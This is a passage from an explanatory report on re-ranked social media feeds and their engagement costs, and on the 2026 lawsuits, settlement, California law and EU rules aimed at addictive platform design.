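Stray's team expects larger effects if a platform adopted these rankers for everyone. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomised trials are poorly suited to measuring collective outcomes such as a society's polarisation. That is a good reason to doubt that small trials capture the full effect, but it isn't evidence that any effect they miss is beneficial.

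Larger effects are most plausible on phones. The extension recorded only about nine minutes a day on the three sites together, while half of the participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media. So the rankers changed a small part of what people saw. Still, the effect may not grow in proportion to exposure. Piccardi's participants averaged 44 minutes a day on X in their browsers, about five times as long, and their warmth towards opponents rose by roughly three times as much. The comparison is rough because their feeds changed for just a week and in a different way.

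Stray also argues that less polarised users will share less polarising material, which improves their friends' feeds. The Bluesky results are evidence against this, at least for ordinary users over two months, because people with very different feeds did not differ significantly in what they shared.

The third argument is that politicians, journalists and other prolific posters would have a reason to write more constructively if constructive posts reached more people. This could matter more than everything the trials measured, because a small group writes much of the hostile material. It could also backfire, because people would write to score well on the classifier. Stray's team dropped a measure of "nuance" from their rankers after finding that it mostly tracked comment length, so people could have raised their scores by writing longer comments.

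### The cost in engagement

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* describes its effects on engagement as small and sometimes positive. The effects are tiny in minutes but not as percentages, because participants spent so little time on these sites on their computers. Time on Facebook fell by about 6.5% and on Reddit by about 11%, while time on X rose by about 11%. The total for the three fell by about 2%, which is not significant at the 5% level.

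The rise in time spent on X is the most surprising result in the trial. The pooled results for time almost exactly match those for the two Jigsaw rankers alone on all three platforms, so they seem to reflect those two rankers more than the full set. A simple average of all five rankers would put the rise on X at 0.13 minutes a day instead of 0.32, because Diverse Approval cut time there by half a minute. Time on X still rose with four of the five rankers, significantly with two, and Stray says the team doesn't know why.

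X's own ranking may not be very good at keeping people on the site, so a different order could do better. The extension also couldn't record phone use, so some of the changes may reflect people moving between devices. Even if people did spend more time on X, that wouldn't mean they liked the new feeds better, since they rated their overall experience slightly worse.

A feed can be less divisive without driving users away. On Bluesky, people enjoyed the diversified feed at least as much as the engagement feed. But on Facebook, the losses were consistent across four of the five rankers and similar in size to the 9% fall when researchers hid toxic posts there in 2022. "Little cost" is therefore a fair description of the results on X and Bluesky, but doubtful for Facebook.

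Some of Stray's team are now building GreenEarth, a set of open-source tools that will let people on Bluesky and related apps use feeds like these. The rankers would then work on phones and keep running for as long as anyone wanted them. However, the users would be volunteers, and most of the posts they read would still be written to do well under other algorithms.

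## Courts, laws and the business case for engagement ranking

Several of the re-ranked feeds in the field tests only slightly reduced the time users spent on the platforms, and on Bluesky people enjoyed the alternative at least as much. Platforms can still have sound commercial reasons to keep ranking by engagement, so much of the pressure to change now comes from juries, judges and regulators.

### Why a platform keeps the ranking it has

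Social media companies earn most of their money from adverts between posts, so their income is roughly

income = users × time per user × adverts per hour × price per advert

A new ranking changes how much time each user spends on a platform within days. When researchers hid toxic posts on Facebook, people spent less time there and saw fewer adverts. A feed that people prefer would raise revenue mainly by keeping more users from leaving, and that effect takes much longer to appear.

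Suppose 1,000 people use an app. With engagement ranking, each spends 60 minutes a day on it, and 2% of the remaining users leave each month. With a feed they like better, each spends 51 minutes a day, but only 1.5% leave each month. These invented figures give the following totals.

| Hours of use per day, all users | At the start | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
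| Engagement ranking | 1,000 | 785 | 483 | 298 |
| Preferred feed | 850 | 709 | 493 | 343 |

The preferred feed pulls ahead after about 32 months and takes about seven years to make up for the hours lost before then. A test lasting a few weeks would show a 15% loss and miss the later gain.

Volichenko's testimony about Take a Break suggests that internal targets make that loss harder to accept. A manager who has to explain any fall in core metrics has little reason to sacrifice usage this quarter to gain user loyalty in three years, even if doing so would benefit the company.

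Platforms also fear losing users to rivals. Meta argues in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) that teenagers who face limits on one app move to another. Meta has an interest in saying so, but the evidence from adults supports it. In the 2020 experiments, people who left Instagram or were given a chronological feed on it spent more time on other apps. A platform that changes alone may therefore lose income without reducing its users' total screen time by much.

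But some users want the recommendations. Larry Magid, an online-safety advocate who advises Meta, switched his Facebook feed to chronological order, found it boring and switched back, according to *Instagram is like a digital cigarette and box of chocolates* (Sataua, 2026). He would prefer less aggressive recommendations that give more weight to the friends and interests users choose. Better feeds can also be good for business, as Pinterest found with its diversity step.

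### The verdicts in Los Angeles and New Mexico

In the United States, a law called Section 230 generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Plaintiffs' lawyers have avoided this protection by suing over platform design features such as infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and recommendations.

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for designing addictive products that harmed a young user, and awarded $6 million in damages. The plaintiff said she had been addicted to Instagram since childhood and had developed body dysmorphic disorder, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in her appearance (Ingram, *That $18-billion Facebook case is based mostly on vibes*, 2026). The judge had ruled that Section 230 did not apply because the claims concerned product design and other matters that were not speech (Techdirt, *Everyone Cheering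 The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta*, 2026).

The damages are trivial for companies of this size, but thousands of similar lawsuits are pending. On 10 August, a federal appeals court rejected an attempt by Google, Meta, Snap and TikTok to stop such cases under Section 230, according to CBS News' *Social media addiction lawsuits against Meta and TikTok can proceed, court rules*. The plaintiffs still have to prove that the platforms harmed them.

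The New Mexico case went further, because the state sought changes to the product as well as money. On 24 March, a jury found that Meta knew it was harming children's mental health and hid what it knew about adults sexually exploiting children on its apps. The jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties. On 6 August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled on the state's claim that Meta was a public nuisance. He compared its platforms to factories and the psychological harm to pollution (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to fund a mental health programme for young people (Lopez, 2026, *New Mexico AG claims 'victory' after judge orders Meta to pay*).

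Biedscheid also ordered warnings on the platforms, restrictions on AI chatbots and a limit of 90 hours a month for under-18s. The limit averages three hours a day, but a teenager could use all 90 hours in 15 six-hour days. The order covers only New Mexico and sets no deadline, and Meta said it would appeal. The order also depends on Meta knowing users' ages, but federal privacy law restricts the information the company can collect from children under 13.

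The two New Mexico awards total $942 million. Investors seemed unconcerned, and Meta made a profit of about $60 billion in 2025, according to Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). At that rate, Meta earns $942 million in less than six days. A legally binding limit on use could matter more to the company than the payments, if it survives the appeal.

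### The August settlement

Meta reached the largest agreement on 26 August, in the second week of the federal trial in Oakland. It settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion, and separately with Texas for more than $1 billion. Together the deals make up the widely reported $18 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Florida and New Mexico did not join either deal. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the multistate agreement, according to Calvert's *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (2026). Meta denied the allegations. Its obligations last ten years.

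Meta must limit under-18s to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram combined, and block their access from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either restriction. Meta must also mute notifications at night and during school hours, hide like counts by default, ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and add "productive pause" prompts. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) adds that Meta must respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours.

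Meta must offer under-18s a chronological feed without personalisation, but *Meta’s new rules for kids go further, but critics say not enough* (ABC News, 2026) reports that they will have to turn it on themselves. It reports that they will also have to switch off autoplay themselves, although Ingram lists autoplay among the features that Meta will turn off by default. Few teenagers turned on Take a Break when it was optional, so few are likely to choose the chronological feed. The agreement does not cover infinite scroll, as Jennifer King of Stanford University points out in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026).

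Some terms depend on Meta's rivals.

| | From the start | If rivals accept similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Night-time block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Meta's payments to the multistate group | About $12 billion | About $17 billion |

According to Calvert, Meta would pay about $5.3 billion more if Google and TikTok both adopted time limits, night-time blocks and better age checks, and each paid about the same amount. (Bansal and Hendrix also list Snap among the rivals.) The states therefore stand to gain about $16 billion by getting Google and TikTok to join, which gives them a strong reason to sue if the companies refuse. The extra payment would protect Meta from losing teenagers to apps without limits. Its chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, told the Daily Journal that the framework would work only if all of Meta's peers joined.

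An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data, and can report concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general. Meta must draw up a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but does not otherwise have to follow the auditor's recommendations. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. If so, parents and researchers will not be able to check whether the limits work.

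### California's law on addictive feeds

California's SB 976 deals with ranking more directly than the settlement. It prohibits platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed", meaning one personalised using their past behaviour, unless a parent verifiably consents. By default, personalisation is off and the feed is limited to an hour a day. By 2027, platforms must also assess whether each user is a minor, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech*.

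TikTok, YouTube and Meta asked a federal court to block the law while they challenged it. They relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court held in 2024 that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects a platform's choices about moderating content. On 5 August 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to block the law because he thought the companies were unlikely to win.

Davila accepted that removing self-harm posts expresses a judgement about what is good or bad, but he considered a personalised feed "merely a mirror" of what users seem to want. A platform recommends cat videos because a model predicts that the user will watch them, not because the company thinks they are good. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court had said it was not ruling on feeds that respond solely to how users behave.

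The distinction is clear for a ranking based only on predicted engagement, but real feeds also involve the company's own judgments. X's staff decide how much a reply counts compared with a like, and YouTube scores videos for authority. A quality score makes a feed more of an editorial product, so by Davila's reasoning the feed might get more legal protection than one designed only to hold attention. That could encourage companies to add such scores, whether to improve their feeds or their position in court.

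SB 976 also targets personalisation rather than engagement. A platform would apparently need a parent's consent to show a teenager a bridging-based feed that used the teenager's history, even if the feed demoted the posts most likely to keep the teenager scrolling. It would not need consent to show a chronological feed of posts from followed accounts, however hostile those posts were.

### The European rules

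Since 2023, the Digital Services Act has required platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of their feed without profiling. Profiling means automatically analysing personal data to predict things such as someone's interests or behaviour. These platforms must also explain the main factors in their rankings.

The Act lets platforms choose what replaces profiling. A chronological feed qualifies, and so does a list of widely popular videos, which TikTok chose to offer. Such a list still ranks by engagement, but it uses users' collective behaviour rather than the individual's. Platforms also don't have to make the version without profiling the default. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make users' choice of feed permanent, because Facebook and Instagram switched back to the personalised feed when users reopened the app.

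Other parts of the Act require these platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to mental health. If a platform fails to do so, the European Commission can act without having to prove, as the Los Angeles plaintiff did, that the platform harmed a particular person. The Commission opened investigations covering addictive design at TikTok in February 2024 and at Meta in May 2024. The first result came in August 2024, when TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw from the EU a scheme that rewarded people for watching videos.

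In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations broke the law. It considered the app's time-management tools too easy to dismiss. Its suggested remedies included disabling infinite scroll over time, introducing effective breaks and changing the recommender system. These would alter the product more than the American settlement does. TikTok rejected the findings. Preliminary findings do not oblige a company to change anything, but a final decision can bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

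### What each remedy acts on

These measures work in different ways, and researchers have tested few of them on teenagers.

| Remedy | What it acts on | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit that only a parent can lift (settlement) | Time on the app | No large trial; TikTok's limit, which asked for a passcode, cut use by 1.4% |
| Night-time block (settlement) | Late use and sleep | Many teenagers in a small British pilot of several restrictions reported better sleep |
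| Muted notifications (settlement) | Cues to open the app | Facebook tested their effect on engagement |
| Pause prompts (settlement) | Unplanned scrolling | Small trials with mixed results |
| Hidden like counts (settlement) | Comparing popularity | Instagram tested this and found no clear gain in wellbeing, according to documents leaked in 2021 |
| No cosmetic-surgery filters (settlement) | Comparing appearance | Meta has not published a trial |
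| Warnings (New Mexico) | Awareness of risk | No trial of these warnings; screen-time information alone did little |
| Optional feed without profiling (settlement and EU) | Ranking | Trials that switched people over reduced use or problematic use, with no clear mental health benefit |
| Personalisation off unless a parent consents (SB 976) | Ranking, through the default | No trial in minors |

The parental lock is the main reason to expect more from Meta's daily limit than from TikTok's. A teenager who has to ask a parent faces a much bigger obstacle than one who only has to enter a passcode. However, parents may lift the limit permanently after the first few arguments, and teenagers may open accounts as adults. The auditor could measure both. Teenagers may also spend the time on TikTok instead, which the auditor could measure only with data from other companies.

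Arturo Béjar objected that a time limit does not change what teenagers see during the two hours they are allowed. He compared it to allowing children two hours of alcohol or cigarettes a day. Josh Golin of Fairplay wanted the settlement to turn off recommendation algorithms by default, because he believes they connect children with predators and lead them to harmful material. The TikTok audits support the concern about harmful material, since accounts that lingered on mental health videos received far more of them. A chronological feed would prevent this, but only for teenagers who chose it.

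None of these laws or orders requires a platform to rank for balanced exposure. They mostly give users a choice between an engagement-ranked feed and one without personalisation, and leave out the intermediate option of re-ranked feeds, which researchers have tested. Legally defining a good ranking would be much harder than requiring an option to turn personalisation off, and a government that chose which political posts to promote would face stronger free-speech objections.

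### Can the law separate design from content?

The states argue that Meta chose features that encourage compulsive use, knew about the risks and misled families about them. They say limiting those features holds the company responsible for its own conduct without requiring it to remove anyone's posts. Haley Hinkle, a lawyer at Fairplay, told Bansal and Hendrix that by asking the court to approve the settlement, Meta had in effect admitted that law enforcers can regulate platform design.

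That overstates what a settlement shows, because companies can agree to terms that a legislature could not impose. Calvert reports criticism that some of these terms would violate the First Amendment if a statute required them. For example, in 2025 a federal appeals court blocked the part of SB 976 that required platforms to hide like counts from minors by default, but Meta has now agreed to do so. Other critics describe the settlement as "regulatory capture via litigation", presumably because a rule that Meta negotiated for itself could become the standard for competitors less able to afford compliance.

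Mike Masnick, who wrote Techdirt's article on the verdicts, thinks the distinction between design and content is an illusion. He imagines an Instagram with the same infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations, but on which every post is a video of paint drying. Nobody would become addicted or sue. If the harm depends on users' posts, he argues, suing over how a website presents them evades Section 230. Every website has to put posts in some order, even if it is newest first, so small forums could face the same lawsuits as Meta without being able to pay for a defence.

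The thought experiment shows that design does no harm without content, but it leaves open whether design matters when the content is gripping. The app one sec adds a pause before Instagram opens, and people back out of about a third of their attempts to open Instagram even though the posts are unchanged. A court can therefore examine a night-time block, a notification or an endless page without judging any particular post.

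Recommendations are a much harder case. At a hearing on SB 976, California cited a girl who lost consciousness after a "blackout challenge" video reached her feed. The harm depended on the video's content, since a recipe recommended by the same system would not have hurt her. A company liable for recommending such videos has good reason to suppress anything resembling them, including videos that warn children about the challenge. Masnick's objection is strongest here, and most critics of the settlement wanted it to address ranking.

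### What the evidence has to prove

Critics also say that courts are acting before the science is settled. Ingram argues there is still no conclusive proof that Meta's products cause addiction or mental illness, at least in enough people to justify the states' case. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) quotes Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University, who thinks "addiction" may be the right word for a small number of people who cannot stop despite serious damage to their lives, but not for most users. She believes that reserving the term for those people strengthens the case for holding platforms accountable, because it directs attention to the users whom platforms may have seriously harmed.

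A small average effect on adults in the experiments does not rule out severe harm to one young woman, which the Los Angeles jury had to consider. But a verdict in her favour does not show how common such harm is, so it is a poor basis for setting a daily limit for every teenager in 47 states. Legislators and regulators may still choose to act before the evidence is conclusive, as Haidt and Rausch urge, but they must then judge whether imposing unnecessary restrictions would be worse than failing to prevent harm.

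Claims of deception require much less scientific evidence. If a company tells parents that a safety tool works when its own data show that hardly anyone uses it, a court can find the statement misleading without deciding whether Instagram causes depression. The multistate settlement covered such claims, and claims that Meta had collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. It also bars Meta from making further misleading statements about its safety features, however the dispute over mental health is resolved.

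The size of the settlement is not evidence of harm either. The four states in the Oakland trial were seeking roughly $200 billion. Even a 6% chance of having to pay that much would be an expected loss of $12 billion, about what Meta has guaranteed, and Meta can spread its payments over ten years.
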